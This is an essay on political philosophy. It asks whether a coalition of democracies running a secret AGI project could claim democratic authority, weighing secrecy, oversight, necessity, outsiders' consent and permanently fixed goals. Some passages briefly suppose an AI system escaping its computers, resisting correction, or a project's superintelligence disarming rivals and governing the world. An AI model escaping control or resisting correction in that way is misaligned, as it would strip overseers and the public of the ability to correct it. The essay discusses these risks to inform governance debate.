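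## Whether a few governments can claim democratic authority for such decisions

Suppose an allied AI project adopted every available safeguard, so that nine parliaments approved its treaty, committees told ministers how to vote, and legislators from all nine countries met every month. Most voters in those countries would still never learn much about what the board decided or why, and about nine-tenths of the world's people would have no vote at any stage.

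A government has democratic authority when people have reason to accept its decisions, even ones they dislike, because they had a fair part in choosing who decides. The project's members would need their citizens to authorise decisions those citizens may not know about, and to do so on behalf of the rest of the world.

Two hypothetical decisions help test the arguments. In the first, the board delays a new model's release for six months because classified tests show that the model could help amateurs make a biological weapon. In the second, the board permanently fixes the goals of a system far more capable than people.

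### Public rules for secret decisions

In *Democratic Secrecy* (1999), the political theorist Dennis Thompson saw secrecy as a conflict within democracy, rather than between democracy and security. Voters can hold officials to account only for policies the voters know about, but they may also want policies that would fail if everyone knew the details. Thompson's answer was second-order publicity, under which a government may keep a policy secret only if it has justified the secrecy in an open process.

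Thompson and Amy Gutmann had already proposed a test for acceptable secrets, quoted in Sagar's *On Combating the Abuse of State Secrecy*. Under this test, the government may hide the details of a policy, but not the policy itself or the fact that it is hiding something. Citizens can debate the policy beforehand and review the details afterwards. For example, a city's residents can debate the use of unmarked police cars without the city publishing the cars' number plates.

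Parliaments could treat the six-month delay in the same way. They could openly adopt a rule that lets the board hold back a dangerous model for up to six months but requires it to announce that it is doing so and to publish its reasons within a year.

Rahul Sagar doubts that such a test restrains anyone. Giving reasons for a secret can reveal part of it, and the executive decides how much is safe to reveal. William Colby, a former CIA director, told Congress that publishing even one figure for the intelligence budget would start a debate about why it had gone up or down, and that the debate would soon reach the details. An executive can use this argument to refuse to give reasons, or to give reasons too general to be useful.

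Colby seems to have been wrong about the budget. In October 2007 the US government published the total for its national intelligence programme, $43.5 billion, and it has published one every year since. Most details have stayed secret, apart from those Edward Snowden leaked. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) discusses a harder case, in which an agency will not say whether a document exists. The agency can still have a public rule about when it may refuse to say, and outsiders can check that it follows the rule.

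Sagar's other objection is harder to answer. A public rule doesn't settle whether a particular case falls under it. Voters might approve delays for "serious danger" and never learn whether the danger was serious, or whether the board wanted to give its members' armed forces six months with the model before anyone else had it. Thompson himself accepted that nothing can replace examining the particular case, so someone outside the board has to do it.

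Secrecy can help voters give informed consent. *Secrecy and Democratic Decisions* (Chinen, 2009) starts from the idea that an agreement doesn't bind people if the other side withheld relevant information. But governments need accurate information about threats to tell voters anything true, and revealing a source may cut off that information. Chinen advises asking proponents of secrecy hard questions and giving their argument much less weight if they can't answer.

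The philosopher Dorota Mokrosinska argues in *Why states have no right to privacy* (2018) that a democratic state's right to rule is "content-independent". People have reason to obey a speed limit because an elected body set it, whether or not they have read the traffic study. If authority doesn't depend on citizens judging the content of each decision, the state may sometimes withhold that content, though officials still have to account for what they do.

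This is a good explanation of why a secret decision can have authority. But citizens still need to know that the right people made the decision and stayed within their powers, and on an allied board, governments they did not elect may hold most of the votes. The Dutch state's right to rule the Dutch does not give American officials a right to keep secrets from them. The Dutch parliament would have to grant that right openly, in the treaty.

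### Who checks the people who check secrets

The usual answer is an oversight committee with security clearance. Sagar thinks this only moves the problem to the committee. An ordinary committee protects the public partly because one honest member can tell voters what the others are hiding. A member of a cleared committee can't, so the committee has to decide what to reveal by some rule, probably a majority vote. A majority from the governing party may protect the government, while an opposition majority may use secrets to embarrass ministers who made a defensible choice.

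Voters see none of this, so they have no good reason to believe that the committee is doing its job. Sagar repeats the argument in his 2013 book *Secrets and Leaks*. According to the Claremont Review of Books, he writes that a small group of legislators who knew every secret would come under suspicion too, because the public couldn't see "their own conduct as overseers".

The executive also controls what the committee sees. Most members of the US Senate's intelligence committee, including Ron Wyden, learned of George W. Bush's warrantless wiretapping from the news. Wyden often remarked that serving on the committee did not mean he was kept informed.

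An allied AI project would have one advantage in oversight because its overseers could come from nine countries and perhaps thirty political parties. A member of the German opposition, for example, has little reason to protect an American president. But the overseers might all want to protect the alliance, and they would all depend on the same board for documents.

Sagar is right that voters would have to take some of this on trust, but evidence can support that trust. Voters have more reason to believe a committee that sometimes publishes findings against its own government, as Britain's has done, than one that never does. Such findings don't prove that the committee is trustworthy, because nobody can count the scandals it missed or buried.

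Sagar concludes that democracies actually rely on leaks. A leaker doesn't need the executive's cooperation, which every official form of oversight does. But nobody elected the leaker or the newspaper, and readers can't check an anonymous source. *Secrets and Leaks* therefore sets five conditions. The leak should:

- reveal real wrongdoing, rather than a policy the leaker dislikes;
- rest on clear and convincing evidence;
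- do no disproportionate harm to national security;
- come only after the leaker has tried less drastic ways of complaining;
- carry the leaker's name.

The Claremont reviewer thinks Snowden met only the last condition. Many people would say he also met the first, since an appeals court later held that Congress had never authorised the phone-record collection he revealed.

An engineer on an allied AI project would find the third condition especially hard to meet, because evidence that a model is dangerous may also show others how to do harm with it. The fourth condition requires somebody to complain to, which is another reason for the founders to appoint a shared inspector.

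### Why not leave it to experts?

The political scientist Robert Dahl wrote a book against what he called guardianship, the idea that if voters can't judge secret technical decisions, they should leave them to people who can. According to Arms Control Wonk (2016), he had already written in 1953 that democratic processes "do not operate effectively" on atomic energy policy.

In *Las armas nucleares*, a lecture adapted from his book *Controlling Nuclear Weapons*, Dahl (1985) grants that nuclear policy is probably the best case for leaving decisions to expert guardians, because few subjects are so complex or matter so much. His main reply is that the most important nuclear questions are moral, and that physicists and generals know no better than anyone else whether a country should retaliate after its cities have been destroyed, or when surrender would be better than fighting on.

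Experts also make ordinary mistakes. American planners put several separately aimed warheads on each missile, although critics with no special knowledge had warned that the Soviet Union would do the same. It did, and arms control became harder. In 1982 the centre that was meant to warn North America of an attack still had no reliable emergency power supply.

Dahl's argument about risk is his most useful one for thinking about AI. Suppose one strategy offers a good chance of avoiding nuclear war for ever, but would kill almost every American if it failed. Another makes war more likely, but the war would kill only a quarter of them. Even someone who knew the exact probabilities couldn't choose between the strategies on that basis alone. A board deciding whether to train a more capable model could face a similar choice between a small chance of losing everything and a larger chance of a bad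 but survivable outcome. Safety researchers can help estimate the chances, but they have no expert knowledge of how much risk other people should bear.

Democracies seem to manage when they leave interest rates to central bankers, but Dahl distinguishes this from rule by guardians. He argues that voters can take back the power they delegate, whereas the subjects of guardians have given theirs up and could recover it only by revolution. By this standard, parliaments could let experts delay a release, because they could change the experts or the rule next year. But if the experts permanently fixed a superhuman system's goals, parliaments could not take that power back.

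Superhuman AI probably weakens the part of Dahl's case about technical errors, since it might make far fewer mistakes than the planners he describes. The moral part still holds, because a better forecast doesn't determine what people ought to want, and a system that told its owners what to want would itself be a guardian in Dahl's sense.

### Weapons that need almost nobody's consent

Elaine Scarry, a professor of literature at Harvard, objects more to how few people have to agree to a nuclear launch than to who decides. In *Thermonuclear Monarchy* (2014), she argues that conventional war has a built-in democratic check, because Congress has to declare it and thousands of soldiers, who can refuse, have to carry it out. A president needs only a handful of officers to launch nuclear weapons. Harvard Magazine's *Nuclear weapons are incompatible with the U.S. constitution and democracy* (2014),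 a feature about Scarry and her book, calls such weapons "out of ratio" and essentially ungovernable.

Issues in Science and Technology's *Bomb Control* objects that she gives too little credit to the scientists and officials who have fought for arms control since 1946. The objection is historically fair, but it doesn't fully answer her point, because arms control can reduce the number of weapons without changing how many people must agree before a president uses one.

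Van Buuren gives a better reply in *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box*, distinguishing the concentration of power that nuclear weapons make unavoidable from the concentration that governments have chosen. Leaders need to decide within minutes only if they want to retaliate before enemy missiles land. They have more time to decide on a first strike. In 1985 the United States estimated that it would have two or three days to do so if the Soviet Union attacked Europe. Much of the concentration of power is therefore a choice. But no vote can call missiles back after a launch, so van Buuren still concludes that nuclear weapons and democracy are incompatible.

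The same distinction helps with AI. If a model is escaping from its computers, somebody has to be able to stop it within minutes, without waiting for a committee. Starting a training run that will take months, or choosing goals for the resulting system, is more like a first strike. A government that says it has no time to ask parliament usually means it is racing a rival, and it should have to show that a few days of closed debate would lose that race.

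AI may worsen the problem Scarry raises about soldiers, because an army of AI systems would need even less human consent than a missile crew does. The people who set the systems' goals would decide in advance which orders the army would refuse.

### When there is no time to ask

Sometimes a government can't seek approval before it acts. Under the argument from necessity, a good outcome can then justify a decision that nobody approved. The decision's legitimacy would then come almost entirely from its results (output legitimacy) rather than from public participation (input legitimacy). Gabriel Schoenfeld defends the secrecy of the Manhattan Project by arguing that self-preservation is a democratic government's most basic task.

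In *Secrecy, Democracy, Necessity* (Blog of the APA, 2026), Mokrosinska examines the argument that necessity justifies government secrecy. The usual version holds that officials owe the public openness until the danger passes a certain threshold, but a new danger can always justify lowering that threshold. British ministers used a veto meant for "exceptional circumstances" to withhold Cabinet minutes about the Iraq war. The Information Commissioner pointed out that the most important minutes would, by definition, count as exceptional. Sagar adds that the officials who claim necessity usually control the evidence for it.

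Mokrosinska concludes that necessity can never give authority to a state, because authority must rest on principles that people can state in advance. This seems slightly too strong, because a threshold for necessity can hold when someone outside the government enforces it. Germany's constitutional court, for example, let nine legislators decide in secret on bond purchases but on almost nothing else. Her argument is hard to answer when no one outside the government enforces a threshold.

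She does leave officials something weaker than authority, the possibility that their act will later be vindicated. Following the philosopher David Owen, she distinguishes this from justification, which rests on reasons the officials could have given beforehand. An act is vindicated if the community looks back and, all things considered, has no reason to regret it. People are then glad that somebody did it, even though it was still wrong.

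Vindication works reasonably well for the delayed release. After six months the board can publish its tests, and voters can decide whether the board was right. If it was wrong, patients who waited for a new medicine can complain and the board can release the model. A delay isn't fully reversible, since a rival might use those months to get ahead. But parliaments can foresee this kind of decision and write a rule for it, so the board should rarely have to claim necessity.

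It works badly for a system with permanently fixed goals. If the goals were wrong, nobody could correct them, and in the worst case nobody would be left to look back. Anyone who did look back would be judging a system that had run much of their world for years and had perhaps influenced their beliefs, so their lack of regret would be weak evidence.

People who argue from necessity can answer that every system has some goals, and that if the board refuses to choose them, its engineers or a rival will. But choosing goals and making them permanent are separate decisions. An emergency might justify giving a system provisional goals that people could change later.

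It is much harder to think of an emergency that requires locking them. The fear that a thief or would-be dictator will change them is a reason to require many people's agreement before any change, but not to forbid change altogether.

The distinction assumes that engineers can build a superhuman system that accepts correction, which nobody knows how to guarantee. If they can't, the irreversible decision comes earlier, when the board chooses to build the system, and parliaments would need to vote before then.

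### Can nine electorates decide for everyone?

A Dutch voter, however well informed, can't consent for a Kenyan. The best-known defence of international bodies that lack their own electorate comes from the political scientist Andrew Moravcsik, who argued in 2002 that worries about the European Union's "democratic deficit" were mostly misplaced. Elected governments control the EU, a directly elected parliament checks it, and big changes need very broad agreement. National democracies also keep much of the work the EU does on its own, such as central banking, at a distance from voters. He thinks critics compare the EU with an ideal democracy that doesn't exist anywhere.

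If control by elected governments is enough, an allied AI project wouldn't need elections of its own. But Moravcsik's case depends partly on the EU being weak. The EU spends about 1% of its members' income and has no army, while a project that built AGI first might not have such limits. His argument also concerns only people whose governments are members, so even if it is entirely right, it doesn't justify the project's authority over people outside the coalition, such as Kenyans.

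Dahl was more doubtful. In a 1999 essay, which Chinen cites on the public's limited part in foreign affairs, he argued that international organisations are unlikely ever to be democratic. Voters have little influence over their own government's foreign policy, and they have even less when decisions move to a more distant body. He thought such bodies were better described as systems of bargaining between bureaucracies. They might still be worth having, but governments should count the loss of democracy against them.

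Moravcsik could reply that few national agencies would pass Dahl's test either. Their disagreement is partly about the word "democratic", since both accept that countries need some of these bodies. The word matters in practice because claiming democratic authority for the board means asking voters to accept decisions they think are wrong. A minister who claims only that the project is useful has to keep showing that it is.

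The philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane proposed a standard between these positions in 2006. They think that global democracy is out of reach for now and that an institution can be legitimate without it. Under their standard, the institution needs the continuing consent of democratic states, must not commit serious injustices, and must do more good than the realistic alternatives. It must also do roughly what it says it does and give outsiders enough reliable information to check and challenge it.

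An allied AI project might meet part of Buchanan and Keohane's standard. It would have the consent of its members but not of democracies outside it, such as India and Brazil, and their consent matters if the project tries to stop them from training their own large models. It might well be better than a project run by one country. The demand for reliable information would be the hardest to meet, because outsiders would have to judge a secret project from what its members chose to publish. The standard therefore also calls for second-order publicity, but for a public that includes people outside the member countries.

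Some critics will find the standard too lenient, because it lets an institution rule people who never get a vote. The all-affected principle would give a vote to everyone a decision affects. The philosopher Robert Goodin defended the principle in 2007 and also identified its main difficulty, which is that who is affected depends on what is decided, and that depends on who votes. Kenyans might be greatly affected if the board releases a model and hardly at all if it doesn't, so nobody can list the voters before the decision is made. Goodin proposed including everyone whom any possible decision might affect. For most important questions, that means giving nearly everyone in the world a vote.

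Critics treat this as proof that the principle is absurd. Closing a factory affects its suppliers, but few people think the suppliers should vote on it. Goodin is more willing to accept the conclusion, but he also discusses second-best remedies, such as limiting what a group may do to outsiders or making it compensate them.

The factory example is also less convincing for frontier AI than for most things. Laws protect a factory's suppliers, who can also find other customers, but people outside the AI project could not opt out of a world that a superhuman system was changing. Van Buuren similarly concludes that the citizens of one state are too small a group to authorise the use of nuclear weapons, because the effects cannot be contained within borders.

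### If the project became a world government

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers the case in which outsiders would have the most to lose. If AI began to improve itself very quickly, the first project to build AGI might soon have superintelligence and be able to automate almost the whole economy, build an army, disarm its rivals and stop others from catching up. If the board had final say over the system's goals, it would in effect govern the world without anyone having voted for a world government. Forethought calls this scenario speculative but worth taking seriously.

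Forethought describes the note's conclusions as "weakly held" and claims only that this scenario makes certain features more desirable. One is control of the project by a coalition of democracies, rather than by one country or all countries. Global democracy would require the United States to give up so much power that it would probably pursue the project alone. Forethought also thinks most of the benefit of representing more people comes from the early increases. Going from one ruler to a hundred million voters increases the number of people represented by eight orders of magnitude, whereas going from hundreds of millions to eight billion adds only about one.

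This measure suits Forethought's purpose of capturing a wide range of moral views, but it doesn't support a claim to democratic authority. Its logarithmic scale understates the last step, which gives a say to more than seven billion people who would otherwise have none.

Forethought also worries that a worldwide electorate would be more supportive of authoritarian rule. In a survey covering 24 countries, 64% of respondents approved of government by the military or a strong leader, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join the project. The difference is large, but 31% is still worrying, and survey answers are weak evidence of how people would vote on AI.

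For countries outside the project, Forethought proposes large benefits and credible promises to respect their sovereignty. This resembles Goodin's second-best remedies and has the same weakness. Those who owe the compensation would decide whether to provide it, and after an intelligence explosion nobody could force them to.

### Temporary authority

Forethought's other answer is to make the arrangement explicitly temporary. Nobody knows how to design a good government for a world with AGI, and people may do it much better later, with AGI's help. The members would therefore claim only the authority to keep things going until a fixed date, when everyone would renegotiate. Voters could reasonably grant a small group that caretaker role even if they would refuse it permanent power.

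Much depends on what happens if the talks fail. Intelsat's interim arrangements stayed in force until governments agreed on permanent ones, so members who liked the existing terms could delay without losing them. An AI treaty could instead end the board's permission to train or deploy new models on the agreed date, so that the strongest member would also need a new agreement.

Even a well-written deadline covers only what people can still change. If a board permanently set a superhuman system's goals in its third year, a conference in its fifth could change who sits on the board but not the goals, which matter more. A temporary body can plausibly claim authority to delay a release, but to claim authority over a system's goals, it would have to leave its successors able to change them.

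The same problem applies to Forethought's plan to fix each country's share of the votes. The purpose is sensible, since a country could otherwise gain power by creating millions of digital citizens. But Forethought admits that fixed shares could become badly disproportionate over time. A deadline for correcting the shares would help, as long as countries with too many votes could not block the correction.

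### Should democracies build AGI at all?

All of this assumes that somebody is going to build AGI. Lazar and Pascal (2023), in *AGI and Democracy*, think that democratic publics should first decide whether to build it. They object that a few companies are now making that choice for everyone, while public debate concerns only the guardrails. Citizens who may comment on how to build AGI, but not on whether to build it, have input but no control over the decision.

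An allied AI project would only partly address this. It would put elected governments in charge, and Lazar and Pascal want a strong public alternative to private laboratories. But when a parliament votes on whether to join, it is not deciding whether AGI should exist, especially if ministers warn that the other members will go ahead anyway. Likewise, a citizens' assembly on the model spec is only advisory if the board can ignore it.

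Lazar and Pascal also fear that if the project succeeded and an AGI governed better than people, people would be tempted to hand over one task after another, until it was setting priorities as well as carrying them out. Experience with automation suggests that people are poor at supervising a machine that usually works. Voters could therefore end up with the guardian Dahl warned about even though no one had proposed one, and the project's own overseers might be among the first to defer to it.

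The main objection is that no democracy can make this choice alone, because abstaining would leave AGI to less democratic rivals. Lazar and Pascal reply that progress isn't inevitable and point to human cloning, which countries largely stopped. The example gives limited support because cloning people promised no military advantage and little profit, so governments had less to lose by forbidding it. Still, the claim that rivals will build AGI anyway is a prediction, and a parliament could ask ministers for the evidence behind it before accepting that it has no choice.

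### Shares instead of votes

Under a rival proposal called open global investment, private companies would develop AGI and sell shares to people and governments worldwide. Governments would regulate the companies and could block unsafe products, but the host country would promise not to nationalise them, tax them punitively or force foreigners to sell. Supporters think that property law is better tested than any new treaty organisation. They also expect that rich and powerful people in many countries would defend it because they owned shares.

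They also argue that it could be fairer. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from zero, where everyone has the same, to one, where one person has everything. It is about 0.89 for the world's wealth and perhaps 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership. A project that belonged equally to all Americans and to nobody else would score about 0.96.

That comparison is with a project run by one country, but the nine founders in MacAskill's draft have about 9% of the world's people. If each of their citizens had an equal stake, the same arithmetic would give about 0.91, which is no worse than the figure for shareholding. If only founders voted, the draft's American majority would raise this to about 0.94. Open investment therefore has at most a small advantage over the coalition on this measure.

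The measure also treats a share as a vote. The richest 1% own almost half of the world's wealth, and a Kenyan farmer with no savings would have no more say in the company than they have on the founders' board. Supporters reply that governments and charities could buy shares for poor people, and that the realistic alternatives would give them even less. That may be true of income, but it is less convincing about control, because companies can sell shares that carry few votes, and the buyers of Anthropic's shares will not choose most of its board.

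Open investment does better on secrecy, because a listed company has to publish audited accounts and warn investors about serious risks, which is more than many classified projects disclose. But the host government's promises would also bind its own voters. If Americans elected a Congress that wanted to take over the company, their government would already have promised not to. Foreign shareholders would also have been no better protected from the June export ban than foreign customers were.

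Forethought thinks the promises would fail anyway. Corporate boards were not designed to control political power, and a chief executive with AGI might simply ignore them. A government that expected this would step in, and officials would end up building a state project in a hurry and without allies.

### Where the positions part

Thompson and Sagar agree that a democracy needs some secrets and that voters can't inspect them. Thompson thinks that openly deciding what to keep secret can make the secrecy legitimate. Sagar thinks this still leaves people whom voters have no good reason to trust to make the important judgement of whether the rule fits the case. Better institutions could reduce this problem but not eliminate it. Someone who demands proof that each secret was justified will never accept an allied AI project, and would also have to reject most existing intelligence agencies.

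The disagreement over outsiders is more basic. Forethought would give them benefits and promises, Buchanan and Keohane would give them information and a way to object, and under the all-affected principle they would get votes. Facts about AI can't settle which of these outsiders are owed, but they do affect how much the answer matters. If AI improves slowly and several countries keep up, outsiders can bargain, buy from someone else or build their own, and a club of democracies is only one power among several. If one project gets far ahead, outsiders may have only its promises to rely on.

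Supporters of a coalition argue mostly that it would represent more people than the alternatives they consider realistic, a company or a single government. Lazar and Pascal do not accept that these are the only alternatives. Readers who are sure that somebody will soon build AGI will probably side with the coalition, but there is much less reason to accept it if governments could still agree to stop AGI development.

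Parliaments could avoid some of these disputes by limiting the authority the project claims. Nine legislatures could openly authorise a board to delay releases, run tests and stop a dangerous model, even if the details stayed secret, because they could withdraw that permission later. None of the arguments here shows how they could authorise the same board to choose permanent goals for a system that would govern everyone.
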